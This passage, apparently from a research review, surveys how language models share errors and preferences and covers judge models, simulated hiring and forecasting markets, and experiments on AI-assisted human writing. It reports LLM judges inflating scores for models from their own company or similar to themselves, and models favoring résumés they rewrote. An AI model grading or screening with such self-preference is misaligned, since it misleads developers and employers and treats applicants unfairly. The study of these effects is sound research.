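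Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming a link between models. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as normal. For instance, a bank comparing two credit models might not care if they agree because some applicants are hard to assess, but it would care if they agree because both were trained on the same faulty records.

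The two leaderboards lead to different conclusions. On Hugging Face, some similarity remained after the correction for difficulty, and it was related to who had made the models and how, rather than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, overall ability explained most of the pattern, but the models there may be too alike for a shared weakness to show up.

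*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that models favor certain option positions in multiple-choice questions, so one in three is the wrong chance rate for two models choosing the same wrong answer out of three. A small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models that accounted for these preferences found only 12 shared wrong answers, too few to show a statistically significant excess over chance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest shared pattern among 24 models apart from overall skill, though it came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right in every rotated order of the options, only a marginal excess remained.

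### One model grading another

Developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers or choose preferred answers for training. A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark some of them as correct.

Kim and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which the judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions, and that when both models are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. These invented figures show what happens to a weaker and a stronger model:

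| Model being graded | True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the judge | 60% | 55% | 9% | 64% |
| Stronger than the judge | 90% | 77% | 4% | 81% |

When an AI model judges a weaker and a stronger model, the weaker one gets credit for mistakes it shares with the judge, and the stronger one loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges, some of which gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. A developer relying on such a judge could miss an improvement that makes a model better than the judge.

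Judges also favor models that resemble them when grading written answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

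Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels supplied by smaller ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where they had initially differed more from the smaller ones. When two models make different mistakes, the smaller model's labels can contain knowledge that the larger one lacks.

Choosing a judge from another company may help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors correlate at r, both accept

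p² + r × p × (1 − p)

When each model's error rate (p) is 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping r at 0.36 reduces that share to 4.2%. In this example, using more accurate judges helps much more than using less similar ones.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they tested 15 open-weight models with classifiers that use each model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

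They also propose a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. Researchers can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes both times, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Answers to open-ended requests are also hard to judge because people disagree about what is good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. All three kinds of score followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good.

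Some of that drop is a statistical effect. When people rate a set of answers almost the same, small random differences affect the correlation more, so even a good judge will score worse. The result doesn't prove that the models have narrower tastes than people. But training on these unreliable scores still teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. If several companies use similar judges, quirks in the scoring could push their assistants toward the same answers even where people have no shared preference.

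### Rival explanations

Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes of the similarity between models are unclear because companies keep their training methods private. They suggest that developers may use shared data or text written by other models. The main possible causes are growing accuracy, shared data and training toward similar preferences, and the evidence for each depends on whether the question has a right answer.

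As models become more accurate, their shared mistakes could look more common even if the models are not becoming more alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mentions a question that all four of its models answered with D when the official answer was B, and it lists flawed questions as one possible explanation for shared errors. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong and every model gives the true answer to those questions. Suppose also that when two models both miss any other question, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time. If two weak models are marked wrong on the same 30% of the test, they will give the same answer on 40% of those questions. For two strong models marked wrong on the same 6%, the figure is 67%.

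This could explain some of the rise in shared errors among more accurate models, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues measured how much. Goel and colleagues did check whether question difficulty was responsible and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Accuracy is a weaker explanation for similar answers to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer for models to converge on. Davey and colleagues found that a model's answers were more uniform, relative to people's, in languages it translated well. That fits a link between ability and uniformity, but Wright and colleagues found a wider range of claims in most newer releases, so greater ability does not always reduce variety.

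The argument that shared training data makes models alike rests partly on the extra errors shared by models from the same company or with the same architecture, and partly on what models leave out. Wright and colleagues compared models' English answers on country-specific topics with Wikipedia. For five of the eight countries, the answers covered significantly more of the range of claims in English Wikipedia than in the local-language version. Models that learn mostly from English text would be expected to share this gap. However, in a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often something appears in the training text could not by itself predict which answers a model would settle on.

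Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) note in *Narrowing the Horizon* that earlier research most consistently points to post-training as the main cause of narrower answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), for example, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the finished assistant's into 3.6. The paper attributes the change to instruction tuning and RLHF together, so it doesn't show how much came from preference tuning, and it covers only one model.

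Goel and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on models from different companies. In a preliminary analysis, they found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. This suggests that post-training contributes to the similarity, but it doesn't show whether the cause is preference tuning or imitation of other assistants. The analysis also used exam questions, where taste should matter less than it does in advice or stories.

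Most shared exam mistakes therefore more likely come from shared data and the questions themselves than from post-training, though post-training may add to them. Post-training probably matters more on open-ended requests, because it narrows each model's answers toward favorites that the model may already have learned from text similar to what other models were trained on. A more direct test would compare base models from different companies with one another, then compare the assistants made from them. If the assistants were much more alike than the base models, post-training would be the likely cause.

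## Simulated hiring and forecasting with language models

Theories of shared hiring tools mostly compare firms whose errors are identical with firms whose errors are independent. Language models' errors fall somewhere in between, and a simulation can show how that affects who gets interviews. Researchers keep the applicants, jobs and hiring rules fixed and change only which model each firm uses, so any change in the outcome must come from the models. A simulation can't show how many employers use such tools or how often recruiters overrule them. That requires records of real hiring, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies. The paper notes that most earlier research took the employer's point of view, although an applicant's prospects depend on the combined decisions of many employers.

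### A market in which 20 firms use language models

Kim and colleagues built such a market from 60 real résumés and 30 real job postings in general IT, web development, and consulting or finance. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well each applicant suited each job, from 1 to 10. In each simulated market, all firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. An applicant whom no firm interviews counts as systemically excluded.

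If firms ranked applicants at random, each applicant would have a 75% chance of getting no interview at a given firm and a 0.3% chance of getting no interview at any of the 20 (0.75^20). When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly the share that would get none if only five or six firms ranked them at random.

The share of applicants who got no interviews was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when they used the latest model from each company. Both increases were small compared with the increase when every firm used the same model. In that case, all the firms interview the same quarter of applicants, so about 75% get no interviews.

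A high exclusion rate doesn't by itself show that the models made mistakes. Twenty flawless judges of the same job would all pick the best quarter of applicants, giving the same 75% exclusion rate as 20 firms sharing one bad model. The shared job description also limits what the rate shows about a real market, where someone who is wrong for one job can apply for a different one.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) found less cause for concern in a test of 50 language models on six prediction tasks. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely left anyone without recourse, and rewording the prompt varied a single model's decisions somewhat. Exclusion also depends on how selective the decision-makers are. If the firms in Kim and colleagues' market each rejected a quarter of applicants instead of three-quarters, at most 25% of applicants could be rejected by all of them.

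### Filling a fixed number of jobs

Counting interviews ignores the limited number of jobs, so Kim and colleagues ran another simulation in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm. Half the applicants went without a job whichever models the firms used. The simulation assigned jobs by stable matching, which ensures that no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they got.

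Applicants who got jobs did best when all the firms used the same model, and they ended up with firms lower on their own lists as the firms' rankings became less alike. When firms share a ranking, applicants in effect choose firms in that order, starting with the top-ranked applicant. With 30 firms and applicants who rank them at random, the people hired then get about their third choice on average.

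Applying widely also helped less when firms shared a model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When firms ranked applicants at random, that person was about seven times as likely. Both results match Peng and Garg's predictions.

To see whether firms hired the right people, the team rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. Among the markets that used language models, firms were least likely to hire the highest-rated applicants when they all shared one model, and most likely when they used each AI company's latest model. The latest models agree with each other more than randomly chosen ones do, but they are also more accurate, which mattered more in this simulation.

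However, the shared model was chosen at random from models that varied widely in quality. The correlation with the hand ratings was 0.46 for Mistral's smallest model and 0.73 for Amazon's Nova Pro. The simulation therefore doesn't show how firms would do if they all shared the best available model.

### The same hiring test before and after post-training

Kim and colleagues compared post-trained models, so they couldn't tell whether post-training had made the models' choices more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared each of ten post-trained models with its base version. The models come from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba, and have 14 to 35 billion parameters.

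Each prompt describes a vacancy and two applicants, and the model must choose one to interview. In one example, the City of Austin is hiring a director of project risk management, and the applicants are a chief engineer and a senior project engineer. The team generated 760 prompts covering 76 occupations by sampling job titles, skills and degrees from a large collection of online vacancies and career profiles. They then made eight versions of one applicant in each prompt, varying the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman and the graduation date to imply an age under 35 or over 45. They ran each version 20 times on every model, reversing the order of the applicants in half the runs.

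An applicant counts as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If each model independently had an even chance of favoring either applicant, the rate would be about 1%. If all ten always agreed, it would be about 50%, because one of the two applicants has to lose.

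Some of the increase in agreement came from models learning to do the task at all, since models are less likely to agree on applicants when their choices don't depend on the applicants' skills. How well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy had almost no effect on the choices of the base versions of IBM's Granite 4 and Moonshot's Moonlight, but it clearly affected the choices of their post-trained versions.

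Bone and colleagues separated agreement about demographic traits from other agreement. For each pair of applicants, they averaged a model's choices over the eight versions to even out the effect of the changing names and dates, then correlated these averages between models. Post-training raised that correlation by 0.377 on average. They also correlated how the models' choices shifted when the name and date changed, and this correlation rose by only 0.092.

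They attribute most of the added agreement to better use of qualifications. How well an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Names and dates explained about 1.5% in both cases.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and qualifications are measured by text similarity, which may not predict job performance. Age bias may also explain part of the larger correlation. The other applicant in each pair kept a randomly chosen age, so models that all favored younger people would agree more often whenever that applicant was much older or younger than average.

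The results for age are the clearest sign of a shared error, because the graduation date changed while the listed qualifications stayed the same. Post-training lowered older applicants' chances of selection by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger applicants, and the shift was negative in eight of the ten models. With the post-trained models, exclusion rates averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Across the eight demographic groups, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained models. Shifts related to race and gender were smaller and came mostly from one or two unusual models.

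To find out which stage of training increased the age bias, Bone and colleagues tested checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The table shows how an older graduation date and a better skills match changed an applicant's chance of selection, in percentage points. The skills column assumes a lead of 0.1 over the other applicant in similarity to the vacancy:

| Olmo checkpoint | Older graduation date | Better skills match |
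|---|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 | +13 |
| After SFT | −10.1 | +19 |
| After DPO | −9.4 | +23 |
| After reinforcement learning | −9.3 | +24 |

SFT doubled the age penalty but also produced the largest improvement in the use of skills. DPO improved the use of skills further and left the age penalty about the same. So preference tuning did not create the bias in this model, though Bone and colleagues caution against inferring much from a single model.

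Exclusion rates depend heavily on the test. When models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across the groups ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% with the base models and from 47% to 55% with the post-trained ones. The increase therefore doesn't depend on forcing a choice between two people, but none of these figures estimates exclusion in a real labor market. The generated profiles are also thin and sometimes odd, such as a vacancy for an electrical estimator that lists a web-security certification among its skills.

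### Ten copies of one forecaster

Errors are easier to identify on questions with known answers than in hiring. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used such questions to simulate a prediction market in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Traders in a prediction market buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, so the price of a share serves as the market's estimate of the probability of that answer.

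In the main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B start with $100 each and trade on 50 questions with two possible answers. A formula sets the prices. If the traders hold a shares in one answer and b shares in the other, then

price of the first answer = e^(a/100) / (e^(a/100) + e^(b/100))

Shares in both answers start at 50 cents. Buying 100 shares in one answer costs about $62 and raises its price to 73 cents. A copy buys shares in its chosen answer if its stated confidence is higher than the price. Copies that do well have more money to bet on later questions.

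The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the market grew from 5 copies to 40. Kohli's nine different models, on a different task, were equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone. Begin and colleagues say the market failed to match the single copy, but its margin of error was about five points, so the result shows only that the nine extra copies brought no measurable benefit.

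The copies could see the current price, so they might have been following one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found that this can have a large effect. They had 13 models recommend songs after reading only titles and lyrics. Each model played hundreds of listeners in turn, and in some runs each listener could see how many recommendations every song already had. Seeing the counts changed which songs a model recommended. In nearly all the models, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the run without counts did.

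In an earlier experiment, people downloaded songs listed either in random order or with the most popular first. The models' average shift was about nine times as large as people's when the order was random, and four times as large when the most popular songs came first. The comparison is rough because the models had a different task. More capable models herded less.

However, herding can't explain most of the correlation in the prediction market. When Begin and colleagues ran copies of Llama separately, the copies' errors still had a correlation of 0.59.

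### Whether preference tuning is the cause

Begin and colleagues blame preference optimization, another name for preference tuning. Their best evidence comes from three pairs of checkpoints, each consisting of an SFT model and the same model after DPO. They report the accuracies and correlations in this table, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model | Accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of ten copies | Squared error of ten copies |
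|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 64.4% | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.27 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 66.7% | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | 67.9% | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | 78.1% | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.18 |
| Princeton's Llama 3 8B, SFT | 54.3% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 0.27 |
| Princeton's Llama 3 8B, after DPO | 58.8% | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

The squared error treats the share of copies that choose the wrong answer as the group's error. Its average square is

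error rate² + error rate × (1 − error rate) / effective number

A group that always split evenly would score 0.25, and lower is better.

DPO raised the correlation in all three pairs, and it was the only difference between the checkpoints in each pair. This is good evidence that DPO makes copies of one model err together more often. The Princeton pair provides the weakest evidence because its SFT model did little better than guessing.

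When the judges are copies of one model, the correlation between their errors measures how consistently that model answers, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO makes different companies' models more alike. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of getting any question wrong, while another always gets the same 30% of questions wrong. Both are right 70% of the time, but errors are uncorrelated across copies of the first model and perfectly correlated across copies of the second. A majority vote of ten copies would be right about 90% of the time with the first model (counting ties as half right) but only 70% with the second. DPO moved the tested models toward the second case, making each model's answers more consistent.

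Begin and colleagues also compared finished models from four families and found a correlation of 0.40 between errors from different families. But they did not measure that correlation before and after DPO, so their result doesn't show whether or how preference tuning changed it.

Factors other than preference tuning also make a model more consistent with itself. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which the smaller Tülu model comes, had a correlation of 0.36 when the prompt included example answers. The correlation was 0.56 after SFT and 0.80 after DPO, so SFT may have contributed nearly as much as DPO, although the difference in prompts makes this comparison less exact. Lowering Llama's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which requires no training, raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85, a larger change than DPO made in either Tülu model.

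The paper's title is also broader than its experiment. The team tested DPO but not RLHF. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so errors may coincide more often than in forecasts of real events.

### Telling merit from shared error

Answers can improve even when the effective number of forecasters falls. After DPO, ten copies of the larger Tülu model were equivalent to fewer independent forecasters, but their squared error fell from 0.22 to 0.18 because each copy had become much more accurate. The smaller Tülu model's accuracy improved too little to offset the lost independence, so the squared error rose. In Kim and colleagues' job market, firms also did best with the latest models, even though those models agreed with each other more.

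Researchers can expose a shared error by changing a detail that should not matter, as Bone and colleagues did with graduation dates. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) varied writing style. They had models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI assistants were common, then tested which versions the models preferred. Most of the models favored their own versions over the human-written ones, even after the team controlled for quality.

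In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not consistently favor résumés they had written over those written by other models, so they may favor machine-written text in general. If so, screening tools from several companies could reach the same decision about an applicant because of how an AI assistant phrased the résumé.

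Checking decisions against outcomes is more direct, but the outcome itself can make errors look related. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Any two forecasts are then too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters' unrelated forecasts average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86, higher than the 0.77 that Spiro found among three companies' models. Kim and colleagues' comparison with hand ratings has a similar weakness, since one odd rating by a person can make every model appear to have made the same mistake.

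Jo and colleagues recommend deciding which causes of agreement to treat as normal. In hiring, that also means deciding what counts as merit, which is partly a moral choice. For example, Bone and colleagues' profiles named each applicant's university, but their measure of qualifications left it out. If models all favored graduates of the same universities, the preference might reflect the graduates' ability or an existing prejudice, and finding out which would require data on how well those graduates did the job.

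## Experiments with people who write with AI

Researchers test whether using AI makes people's writing more alike by asking some participants to write with AI and others to write without it, then comparing how similar the writing is within each group.

### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing preference tuning. The researchers hired 38 experienced writers to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The researchers randomized the order and topics and collected 100 essays of each kind.

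Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations of their text. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. On average, they asked about nine times and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time. The model supplied 36% of the characters in the finished essays when writers used GPT-3 and 32% when they used InstructGPT.

To compare content as well as wording, Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to a list of key points. They then measured how much the lists for a topic overlapped and grouped similar points to count the distinct ones:

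| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Overlap among the five suggestions shown together | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped significantly more than those written with GPT-3 or without a model. The increase over writing alone was about 8%. With GPT-3, average overlap rose about a third as much. That increase was not statistically significant, but the base model may have had a small effect too.

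Padmakumar and He used keystroke records to separate what people typed from what the models supplied. The extra repetition came mainly from InstructGPT's text. The phrases people typed themselves were about as varied as those in essays written without a model, which suggests that the writers had not started to imitate the model, at least within one session.

People used the two models about equally, so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain the difference. Both models also ran at settings that favor varied output. The contrast is therefore good evidence that a tuned model can make a group's writing more alike than a base model does. It can't show that preference tuning was responsible, because InstructGPT was also trained with SFT, and in Olmo 3, SFT removed most of the variety in responses to open-ended requests.

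### Better stories that are more alike

AI can also influence writing that people type entirely themselves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request ideas did so, but they could not copy and paste them.

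A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Stories by writers offered one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by writers offered none, and stories by writers offered five scored 8.1% higher. Ratings of usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story was, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher, respectively. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, while those who had done well gained little.

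The researchers also scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was about 90 for people working alone, 0.87 points higher for those offered one idea and 0.72 points higher for those offered five. Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among stories written alone. The scores themselves rose by only about 1%, but that figure makes the effect look too small because all short adventure stories score high on this scale. The published standard errors imply increases of about half a standard deviation.

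Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. A writer gets better ratings by using AI ideas, whatever other writers do. If every writer uses them, each story may be better, but readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from. A single writer has little reason to avoid AI ideas, because doing so would barely widen the range.

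The experiment shows that individual stories improved and became more alike, but not that readers are worse off overall. Each rater judged six randomly chosen stories one at a time, so nobody compared a large collection of AI-inspired stories with a collection of unaided ones. Readers might accept a narrower choice in exchange for better stories, or they might rate the stories as less novel after reading many built on similar ideas.

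### Suggestions that pull writers toward one culture

Group averages can hide whose style changes. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Everyone wrote in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

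On average, 53% of an Indian participant's text and 42% of an American's came from the suggestions. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays within each country also became more alike, but the increase was smaller.

Some of this similarity would arise with any shared assistant, because both groups were inserting text from the same source. To see which group was moving toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with AI in one country to essays written without it in the other. Similarity was 0.22 standard deviations higher when only the Indian writers had AI than when neither group did, and 0.12 higher when only the Americans had it. Indian writers also used more AI text, but if the effect is proportional to use, matching their use would raise the American figure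 only to about 0.15.

The suggestions changed more than the choice of topic. A classifier trained to tell Indian from American writers was right about 83% of the time on emails written without AI, but only 60% on those written with it, where always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The suggestions didn't reduce grammatical errors more for Indians than for Americans, so correcting non-native English is unlikely to be the main cause. In essays about the festival of Diwali, writers using AI often mentioned sweets, gifts and family gatherings instead of details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi.

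The evidence that AI changed people's stated preferences is weaker. Among the Indian writers, 54% of those without AI chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with it, but the groups had only 24 and 36 people, respectively. The statistical tests of similarity also make the results look more certain than they are. The main test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as separate pieces of evidence, although only 118 people wrote them.

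### The average effect across experiments

Researchers have found similar losses of variety in brainstorming experiments. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct in meaning than those of people using a different creativity tool. Both groups had help, so help alone can't explain the difference.

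The best source for the overall size of the effect is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis that combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people using AI with people working without it. The search covered work published between 2022 and early 2026. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, did not explain it.

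A conference paper on the same data, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen piece made with AI would be more similar to the rest of its group than a piece made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. An effect of this size would be hard to notice in a few pieces of writing, but it could matter across the output of millions of people.

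Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. There was no strong evidence that the effect differed among those open tasks, writing and visual art. Requests for practical advice are more like the transportation problem than the paperclip task, so the average may understate the effect on advice, though the meta-analysis did not test this.

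Some of the studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas still tended to be more alike. If this effect lasts, people who use AI for some of their work could also produce more similar work without it. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat the finding about later tasks as preliminary because it rests on only a few studies. The same is true of their finding that published essays and art have become slightly less varied since AI tools became common.

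### Experiments in which variety did not fall

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found that AI can increase the variety of ideas. In the experiment, 844 people from 48 countries suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. In the control group, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written either a few or many of them. New answers became examples for later participants, forming chains that started again after 20 answers.

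People who saw many AI examples produced a more varied set of ideas than the control group, though the ideas were no more creative on average. In the control group, ideas became more alike as each chain went on, with the distance between them falling by about 0.4 points per answer on a 100-point scale. With many AI examples, the distance rose by less than 0.2 points per answer. AI seems mostly to have kept people from converging on one another's ideas, although Ashkinaze and colleagues describe it as speeding up the growth of variety.

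Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with more varied suggestions. In the original, writers with the same topic all got ideas from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman had GPT-4o play ten characters with different backgrounds and interests, and collected 30 story ideas from each. Ideas from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for ideas from the original prompt.

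Stories by people who could use these ideas were about as varied as those written without AI. The average similarity was 90.6 for people working alone, 90.1 for those offered one idea and 90.2 for those offered five, and the differences were not statistically significant.

With only 97 stories, the experiment could have missed a small effect. But an effect as large as Doshi and Hauser's estimates of 0.87 and 0.72 points is unlikely, because the published figures imply 95% confidence intervals whose upper limits are increases of about 0.5 and 0.6 points. Wan and Kalman also suggest that a single AI idea may have increased variety, but this result depends on the method of analysis. The increase is significant in a model of every pair of stories but not in the more cautious comparison of one average per story.

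The experiments differ in what the AI supplied and in what the comparison group saw:

| Experiment | What the AI supplied | Comparison group | Variety with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | Text to insert, from InstructGPT | Wrote alone | Lower |
| Doshi and Hauser | Ideas from one prompt | Wrote alone | Lower |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Short phrases to insert | Wrote alone | Lower |
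| Wan and Kalman | Ideas from ten characters | Wrote alone | About the same |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Ideas mixed in with other people's | Saw only other people's ideas | Higher |

The comparison group probably explains much of the conflict over Ashkinaze and colleagues' result. Their control participants could copy one another, so AI only had to be less limiting than a small set of recent human ideas. People who wrote alone had no shared examples to copy. The object task is also very open-ended, and the meta-analysis found a weaker effect in tasks of that kind.

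The variety of the AI's ideas plausibly explains Wan and Kalman's result, but their experiment had no group that received ideas from the original prompt. Differences between the two experiments' participants, topics or models could also have contributed. Ordinary users write their own requests, which might make the answers more varied than in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. But that may not be enough to keep people's writing varied. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the AI's suggestions continued what each person had written, and the essays still became more alike.

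The stage at which people use AI may also matter. In an experiment on advertising copy that Wan and Kalman cite, similarity rose by 60% when AI wrote drafts for people and by 32% when it reviewed their drafts. Someone who drafts alone and then asks for comments has already settled on many of the ideas.

### Newer models and the problem of human-only groups

Most of these experiments used models now several generations old. InstructGPT and GPT-4 date from before mid-2023, and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, like Wan and Kalman's, used GPT-4o. Newer models could narrow people's writing less, since Wright and colleagues found a wider range of claims in most newer releases. They could also narrow it more if people accept better suggestions more often. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that the choice of model was the only consistent explanation for differences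 in how much AI raised creativity, so old results may not apply to newer models.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write argumentative and creative essays alone, with one general assistant or with two assistants that had different roles. The experiment used more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. AI improved the quality of the essays, and people who had two assistants produced more varied ideas as a group than people who had one. The two assistants were also different models, so it isn't clear whether the variety came from the models or the roles.

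Finding people who write without AI is also becoming harder. In a math experiment, Kumar and colleagues recruited 614 people online, but only 315 passed their checks for attention and authenticity. The team suspects that automated agents caused many of the failures. If some people in a no-AI group secretly use AI, that group's writing will look more like the AI group's, and the experiment will understate AI's effect.

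Human-only groups are also limited because everyone in them gets the same assignment. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) points out that such experiments show only that AI makes people who are following instructions more alike. They don't let people choose what to write about, which is where people may differ most. Another limit is that in most experiments a person writes and AI makes suggestions, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes, while people increasingly contribute small amounts to work that AI mostly produces.

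### When repeated use makes writers converge

Most experiments last for a single session, so they can't show where years of use would lead. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, approach the question with a mathematical model of writing style. It describes a style as a set of proportions, such as how often a writer uses contractions. After each exchange with an assistant, the writer's style moves part of the way toward a target:

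target = (1 − conformity) × preferred style + conformity × assistant's style

Conformity runs from 0 (a writer who ignores the assistant) to 1 (a writer who adopts its style completely). If writers share an assistant that never changes, each writer's style settles at that writer's target. Their styles become identical only if their targets are the same, for example when they all conform completely.

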